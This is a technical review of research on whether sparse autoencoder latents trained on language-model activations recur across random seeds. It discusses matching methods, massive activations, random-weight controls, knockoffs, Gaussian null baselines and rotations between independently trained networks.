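Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a layer in Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They matched the two SAEs' latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder columns, using the Hungarian algorithm to maximize the average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

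By this measure, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Both SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order, so differences between samples cannot explain their disagreement. Longer training raised the overlap, which suggests that the optimiser contributes to the disagreement. The overlap fell when the SAEs had more latents, as it would if some dictionary columns were surplus, and also when more latents could be active at once. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of the SAE loss, and recommend treating the latents as one useful decomposition among several.

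Unshared latents often had good descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on a detection test, but its alignment with the latent matched to it in the other SAE was only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a latent will reappear in another SAE.

Paulo and Belrose also warn about comparisons between SAEs that share an initialisation. The Google DeepMind team that released the Gemma Scope SAEs reports that they all started from the same seed. Other researchers had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs from adjacent layers, and their success may partly reflect the shared seed.

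Song and colleagues report much higher consistency. They measure it with PW-MCC, the average absolute cosine between decoder columns after Hungarian matching. PW-MCC reached about 0.80 for TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M.

The average of 0.80 and the shared fraction of 42% measure different things, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. Their SAEs were half as wide and were trained on a different part of the network. Song and colleagues also tried many training settings and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, so 0.80 is an achievable score rather than a typical one.

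Agreement depended strongly on how often a latent fires:

| Firings per million tokens | Number of latents | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

We would expect this if there were too little data to learn rare features. The SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent that fires once per million tokens had about 500 examples, while one that fires 1,000 times per million had 500,000. The dictionary could also have too few columns for all the rare features, so that different runs learn different ones.

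Song and colleagues argue that repeated fits of a TopK SAE should find the same features because Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem applies to TopK SAEs. But the theorem assumes exact reconstruction and an extremely large number of suitably varied activations, and SAEs trained on language models meet neither condition. The consistency measured across fits is better evidence of agreement than this argument.

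### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Two runs can find the same subspace but choose different axes within it. To look for this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. For each latent in a chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none.

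The columns of the unstable latents (those that reappeared in at most 5% of runs) had an effective rank of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. The subspaces of the unstable latents also overlapped heavily between runs, but substantial overlap is expected by chance, since two random subspaces that each fill 60% of the dimensions have an average squared cosine of 0.6.

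Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence by training a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE. It worked almost as well on the directions in another SAE, so unstable latents evidently occupy a particular region of the activation space in every run.

This resembles the rotation ambiguity of Gaussian features, in which the data determine a subspace but not its axes. The same pattern would also occur if activations varied around a circle and each SAE divided the circle at different points. Rarity is a less likely explanation, because unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, so even ten million tokens would contain 18,000 firings of an average one.

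Removing the unstable latents changed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many of the unstable latents responded to word fragments or punctuation.

### A dominant component with no unique sparse code

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a case in which the most important latents were the least reproducible. In the middle layers of many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These massive activations put most of the variance along the first principal component, 97% of it in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

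PCA finds this direction, v, easily because its variance is so much larger than any other. A TopK SAE can reconstruct it without having v as a column. Suppose that x = av with a positive, and let u be any direction of length one perpendicular to v. For the columns

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u,  d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u,

the parts along u cancel, and

av = (a/(2 cos θ)) (d₁ + d₂).

This holds for every u and every θ below 90°. TopK limits how many latents are active but not how large they are, so all these dictionaries have zero loss. If only one latent could be active, its column would have to be v. Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't remove the ambiguity when more latents can be active, because it requires activations that combine the features in many different proportions, and these activations all lie on one line.

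At θ = 60°, two runs with perpendicular directions u and u′ would both reconstruct the data exactly, but their columns would have a cosine of only 0.25 between runs. An ℓ₁ penalty would select v itself as the column, because the two coefficients add up to a/cos θ, which is 2a at 60° but only a when the column is v.

The same cancellation makes these latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the language model's prediction loss increased when they set each one to zero. In the 60° example, removing one of the two latents leaves a squared error of a², the same as removing both. Three quarters of that error lies along u, because nothing now cancels the remaining latent's component in that direction. In four models, removing only the parts perpendicular to v reproduced 88–100% of the increase in loss from removing the top 50 latents one at a time.

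Delisle and Tan then subtracted the first component from the activations, trained SAEs on the remainder, and added the component back to the output. The table gives the percentage of latents with a match above 0.7 in another run, before and after this change.

| Model | Variance along the first component | Top 50 latents | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 6 → 99.5 | 48 → 61 |
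| GPT-2 | 97% | 5.5 → 73 | 47 → 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 39.5 → 94.5 | 66 → 68 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 6 → 92 | 63 → 59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 92 → 94.5 | 58 → 61 |

Across the affected models, agreement among the top 50 rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. This is strong evidence that one ambiguous component caused the disagreement, because the optimiser and dictionary size stayed the same. In GPT-2, halving or doubling the number of latents left about 65 of them partly aligned with the component, so the wrong dictionary size is an unlikely cause.

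After the change, 32–56% of the dictionary still does not recur, depending on the model (last column), so massive activations explain the disagreement among the most prominent latents but not among the rest.

Adding an ℓ₁ penalty to TopK in GPT-2 raised agreement between runs among the top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9%, with less than 1% change in sparsity or in the error outside the first component. The number of partly aligned latents grew from 65 to about 1,300, and most of them now recurred, whereas the calculation above predicts that they would be replaced by a single column along v. The one-component model therefore only partly explains why the penalty makes runs agree.

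The effect of the penalty is also relevant to a disagreement between the earlier studies. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than ReLU SAEs with an ℓ₁ penalty, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. In Delisle and Tan's comparison, ReLU SAEs shared 69–85% of their latents and TopK SAEs 46–66%. Delisle and Tan counted only latents that fire on at least about one token in 1,000. Song and colleagues' average also included rarer latents, and their ReLU SAEs had many of these. This difference in which latents were counted may explain part of the disagreement.

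Massive activations distort reconstruction scores too. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

Two latents with similar dictionary columns can still affect the model differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore recommends measuring cosine similarity and also testing whether removing each of two matched latents changes the model's output in the same way. In DINOv2, an image model, the share of matched pairs that passed this output test rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

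### Transformers with random weights

A latent can recur in every run and still reflect the text rather than anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested for this by training SAEs on randomised versions of Pythia transformers with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens, and randomised the rest.

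In their version of automated interpretation, a language model received a latent's description and texts with some tokens marked, then classified whether the latent fired on the marked tokens. The scores were similar for random and trained transformers, as were most standard measures of SAE quality.

However, the test can detect a lack of structure. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained network with a new random vector for every token, so the word "dog" had a different embedding each time it appeared. The descriptions then scored much worse.

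The linear model suggests why random networks keep interpretable features. If the input to a layer is x = As + ε and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix W, the output is

Wx = (WA)s + Wε.

Only the dictionary has changed, and the features s are the same. If the features were independent and non-Gaussian, they still are, so ICA theory still applies as long as W leaves no two feature directions parallel. The current token's identity is an extreme case of sparse structure, because each position holds exactly one vocabulary entry. An SAE trained on a random transformer may therefore find correct columns of A that describe the text rather than a learned computation.

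Heap and colleagues consider a second explanation, that random networks create or amplify sparse structure. They find some support for both explanations in toy examples and leave the question open.

The latents of random and trained transformers differed in one respect, the range of tokens they responded to. In random networks they tended to fire on only one or a few tokens at every layer, while in trained networks the range was wider in later layers. A high description score alone is therefore not evidence of learned computation, but a latent that responds to the same idea in many different words would be harder to explain by the input tokens.

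### Knockoffs

Another control tests whether a latent is related to a particular task. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) applied a statistical method called knockoffs to the 512 most active latents of an SAE for Pythia-70M. The task was to classify 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative.

1. For every latent, generate an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents but no further information about the labels.
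2. Train one classifier on all 1,024 variables, with an ℓ₁ penalty on its weights.
3. For each latent, subtract the size of the copy's weight from the size of the original's to get a score W.
4. Choose the smallest threshold t at which (1 + the number of scores at or below −t), divided by the number at or above t, is at most 0.1.

A latent with no relation to the task is as likely to score below −t as above t, so the number of latents below −t gives an estimate of the false discoveries among those above t. This procedure limits false discoveries, but not the number of relevant latents it misses. Enkhbayar used it to select 129 latents, which doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that the other 75% carry no signal about sentiment.

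The guarantee also requires the copies to match the full joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian, which matches only the means and covariances. SAE latents are sparse and never negative, so they are not Gaussian, and the 10% limit holds only approximately, with an unknown error.

Even an exact version of the test would measure relevance to the task, not identifiability. If two features both predict sentiment and an SAE returned their sum and difference instead, the sum and difference could both pass.

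### Gaussian data with the same covariance

A null closer to the identifiability question replaces the activations themselves. An experimenter computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, draws a standard Gaussian vector z for each artificial activation, and sets

g = μ + Σ^(1/2) z.

The artificial data have the same principal components as the real activations but no information beyond the covariance. The experimenter then trains SAEs from several seeds on both data sets. If the runs agree no better on the real activations than on the artificial ones, their agreement is not evidence of sparse features.

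Matching the covariance matters because the covariance affects how well runs agree by chance. The earlier chance level of about 0.15 was for 16,384 directions spread evenly in 768 dimensions. If the directions come from a Gaussian whose variances fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, a rough estimate of the chance level is about 0.45.

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran part of this control on a toy transformer with about 104,000 parameters, trained to check bracket sequences. He applied an SAE trained on real activations to Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. The SAE explained 94–98% of the variance, nearly as much as on real activations. So in this small network, data needs almost nothing beyond the right covariance for the SAE to reconstruct it well. The baseline doesn't test whether learned columns recur on Gaussian data, which would require training new SAEs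 on it.

Heap and colleagues' control also starts from Gaussian vectors, but it passes them through a trained network. The resulting activations are not necessarily Gaussian, and their covariance may differ from that of the real activations. Korznikov and colleagues used a Gaussian with the same covariance as the real activations to choose decoder columns, but trained the encoder on the real activations.

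### Rotations between independently trained networks

McCann's main claim is that when networks are trained separately from different seeds, their activations on the same text differ by a rotation R, so that x′ = Rx. If x = As, then x′ = (RA)s, and both networks have the same features but different dictionaries, A and RA. Unlike the rotation ambiguity of the covariance matrix, this rotation would not prevent anyone from identifying each network's features, but it would make a direct comparison of the dictionaries' columns misleading.

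McCann tested this on the toy transformer and on nine versions of Pythia-70M. At most layers, an SAE trained on one Pythia network reconstructed another's activations worse than a constant prediction would. He then fitted the rotation that best aligned the two networks' activations on the same text. After this rotation, the SAE explained 85–99% of the variance.

The claim rests on one author's work with small models. His Gaussian baseline shows that, at least in the toy network, an SAE can score well on data that share only the covariance, so high reconstruction after alignment doesn't prove that the networks share features. A better test is whether the same latents fire on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation between their activations rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after the rotation, which suggests that the networks share some features but far from all.

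McCann also claims that the rotations are uniformly random, based on their distance from the identity matrix and their eigenvalues. But a matrix that merely shifts all 512 coordinates by one place would look random by both measures. He separately shows that the rotations are not close to any such reordering. Uniform rotations would also be surprising given the earlier evidence that trained networks concentrate extreme values in particular coordinates.

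Another of McCann's results contradicts the claim outright. He reports an average best-match cosine of 0.91–0.93, before any rotation, between the decoder columns of SAEs trained on different Pythia networks. If the feature directions differed by a uniformly random rotation, the best match among 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. McCann explains the high cosine by saying that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame, but rotating the activations would rotate the decoder columns too. The SAEs may have started from the same random columns and stayed close to them, a problem that Paulo and Belrose warned about. This is more likely because he used only 65,536 tokens to train and evaluate them.

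Comparisons of dictionaries from different networks should still allow for a rotation, whether or not it is uniformly random. A researcher can fit the alignment on some texts, then compare when the latents of the aligned columns fire on other texts. Matching latents by their values on the same inputs avoids the rotation, much as translation pairs made it possible to match ICA axes across languages. SAEs trained on the same network don't need this correction because they all receive the same activations, so McCann's claim cannot explain the disagreement between seeds.
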